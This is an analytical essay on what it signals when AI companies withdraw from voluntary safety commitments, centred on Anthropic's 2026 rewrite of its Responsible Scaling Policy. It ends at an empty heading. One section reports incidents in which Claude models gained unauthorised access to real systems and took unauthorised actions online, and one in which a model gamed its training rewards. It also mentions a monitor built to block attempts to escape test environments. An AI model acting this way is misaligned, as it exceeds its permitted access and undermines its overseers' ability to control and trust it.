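# What withdrawing from a voluntary AI safety commitment signals, and how others respond

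## What it means to withdraw from a safety commitment

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it tests its models for severe dangers, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. In most frameworks, the company names a level of capability that would worry it, promises to test for that level, and lists the safeguards it must have ready once a model reaches it.

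These documents are built from if-then commitments. As Holden Karnofsky (2024) describes them in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, if a model has capability X, the company must have safeguards Y in place, and it will delay release or development if it needs the time. His example is a model that could coach a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of success. A company bound by the commitment may release such a model only if determined users would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A company that cannot meet these conditions should neither release nor keep the model, which in practice probably means pausing development once warning signs appear.

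That last step is the pause commitment, and it is potentially the most burdensome. Safeguards take money and staff, but a pause can lose a company its lead. Karnofsky thought the if-then form would appeal to people who disagree about timing: those who expect the dangerous capability soon get safeguards soon, and those who expect it late, or not at all, agree to little more than some testing. The drawback is that a company has to do little to keep such a promise until the capability arrives. In 2025, companies began having to do more. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that several developers could not rule out that their new models had crossed a threshold, and added safeguards as a precaution. Companies would probably become more tempted to withdraw at about the same time.

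### From the White House to Seoul

In July 2023, the White House announced the first large set of promises by AI companies to a government, eight voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find flaws, to share information about dangers, and to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). Nobody set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept these promises, and there were no penalties for breaking them.

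*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53% overall and 17% on protecting model weights, where eleven companies scored zero. Some of the low scores probably reflect secrecy rather than neglect, since the companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence. Outsiders can't tell the two apart, and the same difficulty comes up again with safety frameworks.

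The idea of promising to pause came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and was not in the White House commitments. Anthropic published the first policy built on it in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that 16 companies had each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, due in France in February 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also commits signatories, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds they have set. They reserve the right to let their approaches "evolve", as long as they explain the changes in public.

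Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, according to the updated edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), twelve companies had a framework. Nine of the twelve frameworks contained conditions for halting a release, and eight contained conditions for halting development. The frameworks vary considerably in how firmly they bind companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that the leading companies' frameworks are fuller than before but still have "weak teeth", because some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

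### Five ways out of a commitment

A company or state can withdraw from a voluntary AI safety commitment in at least five ways, not all of which break a promise, and observers have reason to react differently to each.

Formal withdrawal means openly ending the commitment. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it announced that it was removing its unilateral pause commitments. *Exiting Treaties*, by the legal scholar Laurence Helfer (2005), gives a treaty example. In March 2005, the United States left an optional protocol that let the International Court of Justice hear disputes about the treatment of foreign nationals and their consulates.

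A party can also keep a commitment's name but weaken its text. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) describes such a change at xAI between February and August 2025, and *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found no explanation of it from the company. This is harder for states, which cannot edit a treaty alone. Some Caribbean governments did something similar when they left a human rights treaty and then tried to rejoin with a reservation on the death penalty.

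An escape clause lets a party loosen its commitment under conditions set in the original agreement. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Trade agreements have long had similar clauses, which let a government temporarily restore import barriers if a surge of imports is seriously injuring its producers. A party that invokes such a clause correctly has kept its commitment, although a commitment with a loosely worded escape clause may require little.

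Breach is acting against a commitment that is still in force. The Seoul signatories owed the public a framework by February 2025, and at the end of that year METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signatories without one, Mistral AI and Zhipu AI among them. Among states, the United States breached the main convention on consular relations when its authorities failed to tell foreign nationals facing the death penalty that they could contact their consulates. (The 2005 withdrawal grew out of the same cases. Washington admitted the breaches, disputed the remedy, left the protocol that gave the court its jurisdiction, and stayed in the convention itself.)

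Finally, a party can refuse to sign or ratify an agreement. Bengio and colleagues' list of signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as of December 2025, does not include Meta, and the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. A party that refuses disappoints others but does not break a promise they relied on.

Withdrawal and replacement can happen in one document, because a company usually withdraws a single commitment by publishing a new version of the whole framework. They differ in whether the company openly tells readers that the old promise is gone.

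### How a state leaves a treaty

Most modern treaties contain a withdrawal clause. A government that wants to leave sends a written notice to the depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's records and informs the other parties. The withdrawing government usually doesn't need anyone's consent or have to give a reason. The notice must come from someone with authority to speak for the state. If the signatory is not the head of state, the head of government or the foreign minister, the other parties may ask for proof of that authority (Helfer, 2019, *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*).

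After giving notice, a state must keep meeting its obligations until the notice period ends, which takes ninety days under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and two years at the International Labour Organization. The state may also revoke its notice during this period. South Africa gave notice in October 2016 that it would leave the International Criminal Court, but a South African court held that the government had needed parliament's approval first, and the government revoked the notice in March 2017. After a state leaves, it is still responsible for violations it committed before the exit took effect, and many investment treaties continue to protect existing investors for another ten to twenty years.

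When a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the legal presumption is that states may not leave, but some have left anyway. Indonesia, for example, withdrew from the United Nations in 1965 and returned within a few years.

### Why Helfer separates exit from breach

Scholars of international relations often model cooperation as a game in which each player either cooperates or defects. Helfer objects that "defection" then covers two acts that have little in common, breaching a treaty and exiting it. A state that breaches a treaty commonly tries to hide it, while a state that exits has to announce it. Breach is unlawful, so injured partners may suspend their own obligations in response. Exit under the treaty's terms is lawful, so partners who retaliated in that way could themselves be in violation. However, a state that exits loses its place in the treaty and its say in how the rules develop, while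 a state that breaches keeps both.

A careless official, a court or a legislature can put a country in breach of an agreement, whereas formal exit usually takes a decision by the executive. A state can also use exit, or the threat of it, as leverage over the remaining members. And because an exit clause lets them leave, states can agree to deeper commitments than they would otherwise risk.

Helfer offers a reason why a government would leave openly when it could cheat quietly and probably not be caught. He argues that an open exit, with notice and an explanation, shows a somewhat backhanded respect for the rules, and so may do the state's reputation little harm. After the United States withdrew in 2005, an American official made this sort of case. He stressed that the court had read the convention in an unexpected way, and that the United States would still honour the convention and comply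 with the judgments already against it.

Helfer says the argument works best when exits are rare, because a state that leaves treaty after treaty looks much like one that keeps violating them. It fails when a state takes the benefits and leaves before its own turn to perform. For example, the United States accused North Korea of violating the non-proliferation treaty for years before it quit, and an exit of that kind earns no credit for honesty. Leaving a major organisation may also do more lasting damage than breaking one rule. The legal differences between exit and breach are well established, but Helfer calls the claim about reputation a conjecture, and it needs evidence on how other states behave afterwards.

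### How a company framework differs from a treaty

Parties to a treaty exchange promises, but a framework is usually one company's promise to the public, and no other company gave anything in return for it. When the company drops the promise, its rivals have no bargain to enforce and no matching concession to take back. That leaves customers, employees, investors and governments to respond, and each would rather somebody else did the objecting. Helfer describes the same free-rider problem among states that want to punish an exit by means outside the treaty, even though states are fewer and better organised than the public. Rivals gain no new legal freedom from the withdrawal, since the other company's framework never bound them. If they loosen their own frameworks, it will be because competition has become harder or because they no longer face an awkward comparison with the other company's.

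The Seoul commitments come closer to a treaty, since twenty companies have agreed to one text. A company that deletes its pause commitment has validly amended its own framework, but it has arguably breached the Seoul text, in which it promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot keep below set thresholds. The breach is debatable because the same text lets companies change their approaches over time and largely set their own thresholds. No court or committee exists to decide the question, so observers will judge for themselves and will probably disagree.

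A framework also has no notice period. In the version METR reviewed in December 2025, Anthropic promised to publish changes before they took effect, but it set no minimum interval. South Africa's five months gave a court time to intervene. When a company announces a change it has already made, its staff, its customers and any government that might have offered something in exchange can only react. This matters a great deal if the company means withdrawal as a bargaining move, because bargaining needs time between the threat and the act.

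Voluntary safety commitments also have no depositary, an official body that receives notice of a withdrawal and passes it on. Readers therefore depend largely on the company's own description of what it has changed, even though the EU and California now impose some duties to publish and explain revisions. Readers who miss a change can't take it into account when deciding how much to trust the company.

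Companies can also amend their commitments on their own. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes to its policy, and the board approved them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. At Microsoft, the Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes. Some companies seek outside advice, but none of the procedures METR quotes requires an outsider's consent. Companies therefore amend their policies often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, a much faster rate of change than most treaties see.

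This weakens Helfer's argument in two ways. A company that announces a withdrawal deserves some credit for not quietly ignoring its promise, just as a state does. But the company is following an exit rule it wrote for itself, rather than one it agreed with others as a state does, and it gives up no seat by withdrawing. Observers may therefore treat the withdrawal as routine, or they may conclude that the promise never meant much, in which case the company had little trust to lose.

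### Three accounts of why parties withdraw

On the signaling account, withdrawal shows how reliable a party's promises are, so observers trust that party less afterwards. On the domestic-politics account, withdrawal results from changes inside the party or pressure on it, and shows little about its lasting reliability. For a company, that pressure can come from its owners, board, staff, customers and home government. On the bargaining account, a party withdraws, or threatens to, in order to get different terms.

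A real case can contain some of each, but the accounts lead to different expectations about what happens next. If withdrawal signals unreliability, trust should fall even among observers the old commitment did not protect, and future partners should ask for firmer guarantees. If it comes from internal politics, observers who understand the pressure should discount it, and trust may recover when the leadership or the pressure changes. Withdrawal spreads when other parties leave because they no longer expect restraint from the first one, but parties under the same pressure might have left anyway, in which case their exits would be little evidence of the first party's influence. The bargaining account, in which a party withdraws to get new terms, requires someone on the other side with something to offer, and it is less plausible when the party neither asks for anything nor gets anything.

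## How Anthropic gave up its pause commitment in 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023 and removed the policy's central promise on 24 February 2026. This withdrawal is easier to follow in detail than any other by an AI company, because Anthropic keeps dated copies of the old versions online and has explained the change at length.

### The promise of 2023 and its escape clause

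Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the 2023 policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" until the company had measures that would keep the risk acceptable. The policy took the if-then form, requiring a pause if the safeguards weren't ready in time, and grouped those safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, for example, required stronger defences than ASL-2 against misuse and theft of model weights. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in some detail. When it announced the 2026 rewrite, it acknowledged that it had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined (Anthropic, 2026), so the policy was vaguest at the levels where a pause was most likely.

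The policy had an escape clause from the start. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, traces how it changed. In 2023, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI itself would help with the defence. In version 2.0, of 15 October 2024, the company widened the clause to say it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

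This was a large change, because the first clause required somebody to be close to causing a disaster, while the second required only that a rival be equally capable and less careful. It was also easy to miss. The changelog reprinted in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists eleven notable changes in version 2.0, but not the wider clause. The entry for version 2.0 begins by affirming the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

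Anthropic made smaller adjustments in the same period. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. In March 2025 (version 2.1) it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. On 14 May 2025 (version 2.2) it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, and it activated ASL-3 for the first time that month. None of these revisions changed the pause commitment, but the company was already in the habit of revising requirements as they came due.

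### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Version 3.0 no longer contains the general promise to stop training and releasing models whenever Anthropic cannot keep their risks acceptable. Two narrower promises to delay remain, in an appendix about competitors. First, if Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. Second, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

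Rivals' behaviour also mattered under the old policy, through the escape clause, but Williams and Freund point out that the default has changed. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors lacked them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it is clearly ahead. The difference matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing, which is probably most of the time. Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether either scenario applies. A company in doubt would have had to hold back under the old rule but can continue under the new one.

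Anthropic also weakened its commitment to the stronger security standards. RAND, an American research organisation, grades the protection of model weights, and its Security Level 4 is meant to stop theft by state-level attackers. Williams and Freund equate this level with the old policy's ASL-4 security standard. Version 3.0 includes it only among the "industry-wide recommendations", which Anthropic thinks all leading developers should follow but says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

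Anthropic also changed its thresholds for automated AI research. Version 2.2 had two. A model reached the first if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the second if it could dramatically speed up the rate at which AI systems scale. At the first threshold, the company had promised an "affirmative case", a document showing how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 has one threshold, which a model reaches if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic had already measured the second threshold this way, so in effect it removed the first and the promise attached to it.

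Anthropic kept the protections already in place. It committed, whatever its competitors do, to keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons. These include classifiers (programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers), limits on who gets exemptions, and security controls. Williams and Freund consider it somewhat important that the company lowered no existing safeguard and gave up only future ones. Anthropic also kept its Responsible Scaling Officer, a channel for staff to report violations anonymously, and a roughly annual outside review of whether it follows its procedures.

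The most substantial of the three things Anthropic added in place of the pause commitment is the Risk Report, which it must publish every three to six months. Each report covers all its public models and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks. The company has to state how much risk remains after its safeguards and explain why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. Approval from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer is normally enough, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report if its argument relies heavily on competitors posing similar dangers anyway. Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a highly capable model and the company has cut so much from the public version that an outside researcher couldn't judge its conclusions.

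The second addition is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with dates, which Anthropic calls "not hard commitments". Third, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better than its own and that it could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic does not promise to delay a model while it catches up.

Anthropic has a reasonable record of meeting its Roadmap goals so far. By April 2026 it had launched the unconventional security research projects it had promised. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, on 6 October it finished an automated system for finding ways around its weapons classifiers, almost three months early. But the company sets these goals and judges for itself whether it has met them, and Williams and Freund criticize the Risk Reports for the same reason.

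### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic mainly argues that it faced a collective action problem, in which each party would do better if all held back but none gains by holding back alone. It says that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark also quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

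In the announcement, Anthropic listed what had gone wrong since 2023. It had expected that when models reached capability thresholds, the risks would be clear enough to persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its models scored well enough on quick tests of biological knowledge that it could not argue strongly that they were safe, while longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results and took so long that newer models had arrived by the time they finished. The political climate had also turned against regulation, and some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND describes its top level, Security Level 5, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it said this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

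These are serious reasons, but the collective action problem cannot explain the whole change. Since 2024 the escape clause had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards in exactly the situation the company described, and Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that this situation "has not yet arisen". It could have kept the promise and invoked the clause if the situation arose.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, explained the company's reasoning about incentives in a long post, which Williams and Freund summarise. At the higher levels, finding that a model had crossed a threshold would have required very costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to make that finding. Keeping the clause in reserve would also have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own models added little to the danger. Williams and Freund conclude that dropping the promise openly was better than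 either pausing and falling behind or keeping a promise that Anthropic wouldn't follow. They also think that the company's own logic should have led it to campaign harder for regulation, and that it could have made more unconditional promises, such as requiring board approval to release models above a certain capability.

One episode shows how the incentive might have worked. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of the two AI research thresholds, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it removed the threshold. A critic could say that Anthropic removed a threshold it was about to cross. By Karnofsky's argument, this is the kind of unclear judgement that a heavy penalty distorts. The timing fits both readings, but Anthropic had been preparing the rewrite for about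 a year, and crossing this threshold called for a written case rather than a pause. Anthropic was already publishing a report on sabotage risks that overlapped with what the written case would cover.

### How firm the old promise was

Whether Anthropic broke its word depends on what it had promised, and people disagree about that. Karnofsky writes of a move away from "implied unilateral commitments", which suggests that readers had inferred more than the company meant. Williams and Freund report that others think the commitment was stronger than Anthropic's side now suggests. They themselves think that it was conditional in principle, because the escape clause covered all of it, but that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it.

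Outsiders read the pause commitment as binding. AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* quotes its co-executive director, Sarah Myers West, as saying that under the policy, if the company believed its tools had outgrown its ability to control them, "they would stop building them", with no mention of an exception for competitors.

The best evidence for her reading is Anthropic's introduction to version 3.0, where the company wrote that the previous policy had committed it to bring risks down to acceptable levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That is hard to reconcile with the escape clause, and it suggests that Anthropic also saw the old policy as unconditional when it wrote the new one. The promise was in the first sentence of the executive summary and the clause was in a footnote, so an employee or a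 legislator could reasonably rely on the promise, even if a lawyer would have found the exception. Williams and Freund were less troubled by the loss of the pause commitment than others because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. Some observers have since lost trust in the company's newer commitments.

### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic revised the policy four more times, on 2 April, 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026 (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, 2026).

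The April revisions mostly added clarity or oversight. In version 3.1, Anthropic stated explicitly that it could pause even when the policy did not require it. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In version 3.4, Anthropic wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer in cases its commitments do not cover. This is a statement of intent, and nobody could show that the company had violated it.

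The later two are harder to classify. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. A model used to cross it by significantly helping a capable team. Now it must be able to replace a world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise need to recruit. This looks like a higher bar, although Anthropic says the new wording matches the threat better. Before version 3.4, all staff with regular clearance were guaranteed access to fully unredacted Risk Reports. Anthropic now guarantees that access to at least 200 employees, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some information.

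The AI research threshold changed twice, in versions 3.1 and 3.4. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate and automation is plausibly a large part of the cause. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use 3 times as much computing power and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times. In July, Anthropic added that the threshold would not count as crossed if overall progress stayed constant or slowed, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

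On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its planned share offering, Anthropic stated that it had met this threshold. It based this finding on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. Under version 2.2, the finding would have obliged the company to have much stronger safeguards ready or to pause, unless it invoked the escape clause. Under version 3.4, the finding leads to outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports and a list of planned security and monitoring work, and it can activate the two conditional promises to delay. This weakly supports the argument about incentives, since Anthropic declared the threshold met after it had loosened the resulting obligations, but the models had also improved a great deal since February.

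### The pauses that followed

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that leading developers pause together under verification, but declined to pause alone. On 14 August it published a 186-page report and said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. Axios's *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI, which had just adopted new safety practices because of worries about its upcoming model, Astra.

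Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had paused part of its training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what led to the pause. On 30 July the company had reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for testing, and an outside tester's misconfigured environment had left the models connected to the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case from its own testing, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online.

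Anthropic responded by pausing outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. For several weeks it also stopped using its higher-risk environments for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. It used the time to build a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment. By the end of August most of this training had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for review. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described a pause in training unreleased models after two incidents in late July. Anthropic described a narrower pause and dated the Mythos 5 report to August.

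The pause probably overlapped with the statement of 14 August. The two are compatible, since Anthropic had stopped one part of its training and not the development of its best models. But a reader of the August report could easily have concluded that nothing had stopped. Anthropic had also slowed its work earlier in the year without publicly promising to. In February it discarded three days of training on one model after seeing it game its rewards, and in April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month.

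Anthropic took a larger step on 30 November, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). This is much closer to what the 2023 policy had promised, and it came less than three weeks after the company said it had met its AI research threshold.

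In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), described the company's measures as voluntary, unilateral first steps towards rules he wants in law, and said Anthropic hopes to formalise these measures over time. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and said developers should slow down instead. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe it could not build AI safely.

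Anthropic has paused twice since withdrawing its promise to pause, and it did so alone, which it had said in February it could not commit to doing. These pauses bind the company less than the promise did, because it chose when each began and what it covered, and it can end the current one when it likes, whereas the old policy tied resumption to having the safeguards in place. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of ad hoc decisions. The pauses also haven't yet tested how much Anthropic would give up. They have lasted weeks, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that its shares rose on the November news. Training of the next model is due to begin in January 2027. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported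 that the company also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January.

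## The view that withdrawal signals an unreliable partner

Readers of the framework that Anthropic plans for January will have to guess what the company would do if keeping to it began to hurt the company, and what happened to the pause commitment is some of the best evidence they have. On the signaling account, that evidence should make them doubt that Anthropic would keep to the framework. Companies differ in how much they would give up to keep their word, and those that would give up little are the most likely to withdraw when a promise begins to hurt. A withdrawal is therefore evidence that a company is one of them.

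### Why a promise has to be costly to break

A company that does not intend to pause can promise to pause as easily as one that does. Both want the trust of staff, customers and governments, so the promise helps observers tell them apart only if breaking it would hurt the company. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1997), describes two ways a national leader can make a message credible. A leader can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, or tie hands by creating a penalty that applies only if the leader fails to follow through. These penalties are called audience costs because the political audience at home imposes them.

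In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, and they never bluff by creating audience costs and then backing down when challenged. Fearon noted that real leaders don't always behave this way and left the reason as a puzzle. If the model held for companies, a company whose hands were really tied would not withdraw from its commitment. When a company does withdraw, either the audience costs were lower than they appeared or the company badly underestimated how burdensome the commitment would become.

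Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more kinds of cost. Installment costs come later whatever happens, as when a state has to maintain a military base it built to show that it would defend an ally. Reducible costs come at the start, but the party can offset them by keeping its word. In Quek's experiments, sunk, tied-hands and installment costs made a signal more credible only when they were high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. If the same holds for AI companies, a promise that a company could drop with only a week of bad press should gain it almost no credibility.

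*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applies all four mechanisms to AI. Public commitments to test and evaluate models count as tying hands, and large investments in testing facilities count as sunk costs. The brief also compares Anthropic with OpenAI. Anthropic made its safety commitments more believable by giving up revenue when it held back its first chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similarly capable one. OpenAI gained less credibility from publishing a "system card" describing the risks of its model GPT-4, because its release of ChatGPT four months earlier had led competitors to rush.

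A pause commitment is a tied-hands signal. A company gives up nothing by publishing it, and its credibility depends on what employees, customers, investors and officials would do if the company dropped it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) explain how large that penalty must be for states, considering how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The penalty for breaking such a promise must exceed what even a highly aggressive government would expect to gain by breaking it. Otherwise, an aggressive government could feign restraint until it had the advantage, then renege.

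Patell and Guest add two difficulties. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that looks severe today may look trivial once AI has made the prize much larger. The second, the type shift problem, is that the people in charge may change or come to want different things, so a sincere promise stops being good evidence. Both apply to companies in a milder form. Anthropic gave up little in 2023 by promising to pause at some later date. By 2026 it could have lost its place among the leading developers through a long pause, and the displeasure of people who cared about the promise had probably not grown as much as that risk.

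### One reputation or several

A party that breaks its word faces audience costs. It also suffers longer-lasting damage to its reputation, because a party known to break promises gets less in return for its next one. In *Reputation and International Law* (2006), the legal scholar Andrew Guzman offers a simple model of how a state gains and loses a reputation for keeping its promises. Every state gives something up by complying with an agreement. Observers expect a state with a good reputation to comply if the sacrifice is no greater than X, and a state with a bad reputation to comply only up to a smaller amount, Y.

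Observers therefore learn something only when the sacrifice lies between Y and X. Below Y, every state complies. Guzman gives the example of a treaty in which Iceland and Lesotho promise not to invade each other. Keeping that promise would improve neither state's reputation. Above X, everyone expects a violation, so it does no harm to the state's reputation, as when a state in civil war fails to send environmental inspectors into dangerous areas. Between Y and X, complying improves a state's reputation with observers who expected it to defect, and defecting damages its reputation with those who expected it to comply.

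For about its first two years, Anthropic's pause commitment was easy to keep because no model had reached the levels at which a pause was likely, so the company deserved little credit for keeping it. Its conduct became informative when models came close to the thresholds. Guzman assumes, however, that observers know what compliance would cost, and outsiders have only a rough idea of what a pause would cost an AI company. Someone who thinks a pause would be ruinous will expect even a reliable company to withdraw and so will learn nothing from the withdrawal, while someone who thinks it affordable will learn a good deal.

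Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, accept that reputation matters but think its effects are narrower. Their example is a teenager who claims to be an expert programmer and makes a mess of your website. If he has just moved into the neighbourhood, you may decide that he is untrustworthy and drop your plan to pay him to look after your house. If he has worked for you reliably for years, you conclude only that he knows less about programming than he thinks, and you still hire him to look after the house. They argue that states likewise have several reputations, often one for each kind of agreement. This would explain why a state's compliance differs so much from treaty to treaty.

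On their theory, a party that breaks one agreement should be trusted less to keep another only if the burdens of keeping the two rise and fall for similar reasons and the party values the second no more than the first. Guzman replies that reputation still matters when a state has several. For example, a state with a good reputation in trade and a bad one in environmental matters has a strong reason to keep its trade commitments. That is a fair answer to the claim that reputation is irrelevant, but any one defection still does less damage than it would if a state had a single reputation.

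In the same week that Anthropic withdrew from its commitment, it refused a Pentagon demand to lift its restrictions on using Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, although the defence secretary had threatened it with serious consequences. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), an issue of a weekly newsletter on AI, found it ironic that Anthropic should take that stand while gutting a principle that had set it apart. Downs and Jones would probably find it less odd, because the pressure against pausing comes from rivals and the pressure against a usage restriction comes from a customer, and a company may resist one and yield to the other. But they also make an exception for new states, about which others know little. AI companies are also young, and many observers have little experience of them.

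### How much one withdrawal should lower trust

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how large the loss of trust should be. Let R mean that a company is reliable, U that it is unreliable, and W that it withdraws. Then

P(R | W) = P(R) × P(W | R) ÷ [P(R) × P(W | R) + P(U) × P(W | U)]

where P(R | W) is the probability that the company is reliable given that it has withdrawn. Suppose an observer starts out 70% confident that a company is reliable, and believes that 20% of reliable companies and 60% of unreliable ones would withdraw in its situation. Out of 100 such companies, 70 are reliable and 14 of those withdraw, while 30 are unreliable and 18 of those withdraw. That makes 32 withdrawals, 14 of them by reliable companies, and 14 ÷ 32 is about 44%. One withdrawal has taken the observer from fairly confident to slightly doubtful.

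The size of the fall depends on the ratio between the two withdrawal rates, not on how high they are. The observer starts with odds of 7 to 3 that the company is reliable. Reliable companies withdraw a third as often as unreliable ones, so a withdrawal cuts those odds to a third, or 7 to 9. The table applies the same 70% starting point to other pairs of rates.

| Reliable companies that withdraw | Unreliable companies that withdraw | Confidence after a withdrawal | Confidence if the company does not withdraw |
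|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 44% | 82% |
| 2% | 6% | 44% | 71% |
| 60% | 90% | 61% | 90% |
| 40% | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| 20% | 10% | 82% | 67% |

The second row resembles the early years of a pause commitment, when hardly anyone has a reason to withdraw. A company that stays gains one percentage point, and a company that leaves loses as much as in the first row. In the third row, competition is strong enough that most reliable companies withdraw too, so a company that leaves loses much less. If reliable and unreliable companies withdraw equally often, a withdrawal doesn't help observers tell them apart.

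Nobody has measured these rates for AI companies, and there have been too few withdrawals to try. The calculation is mainly useful for showing what people disagree about. People who defend Anthropic by pointing to its competitors are arguing that a reliable company would have done the same, which would put the ratio closer to one. The ratio would be further from one if, as others say, a company of integrity would have paused or would never have made the promise.

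### The critics' argument about company promises

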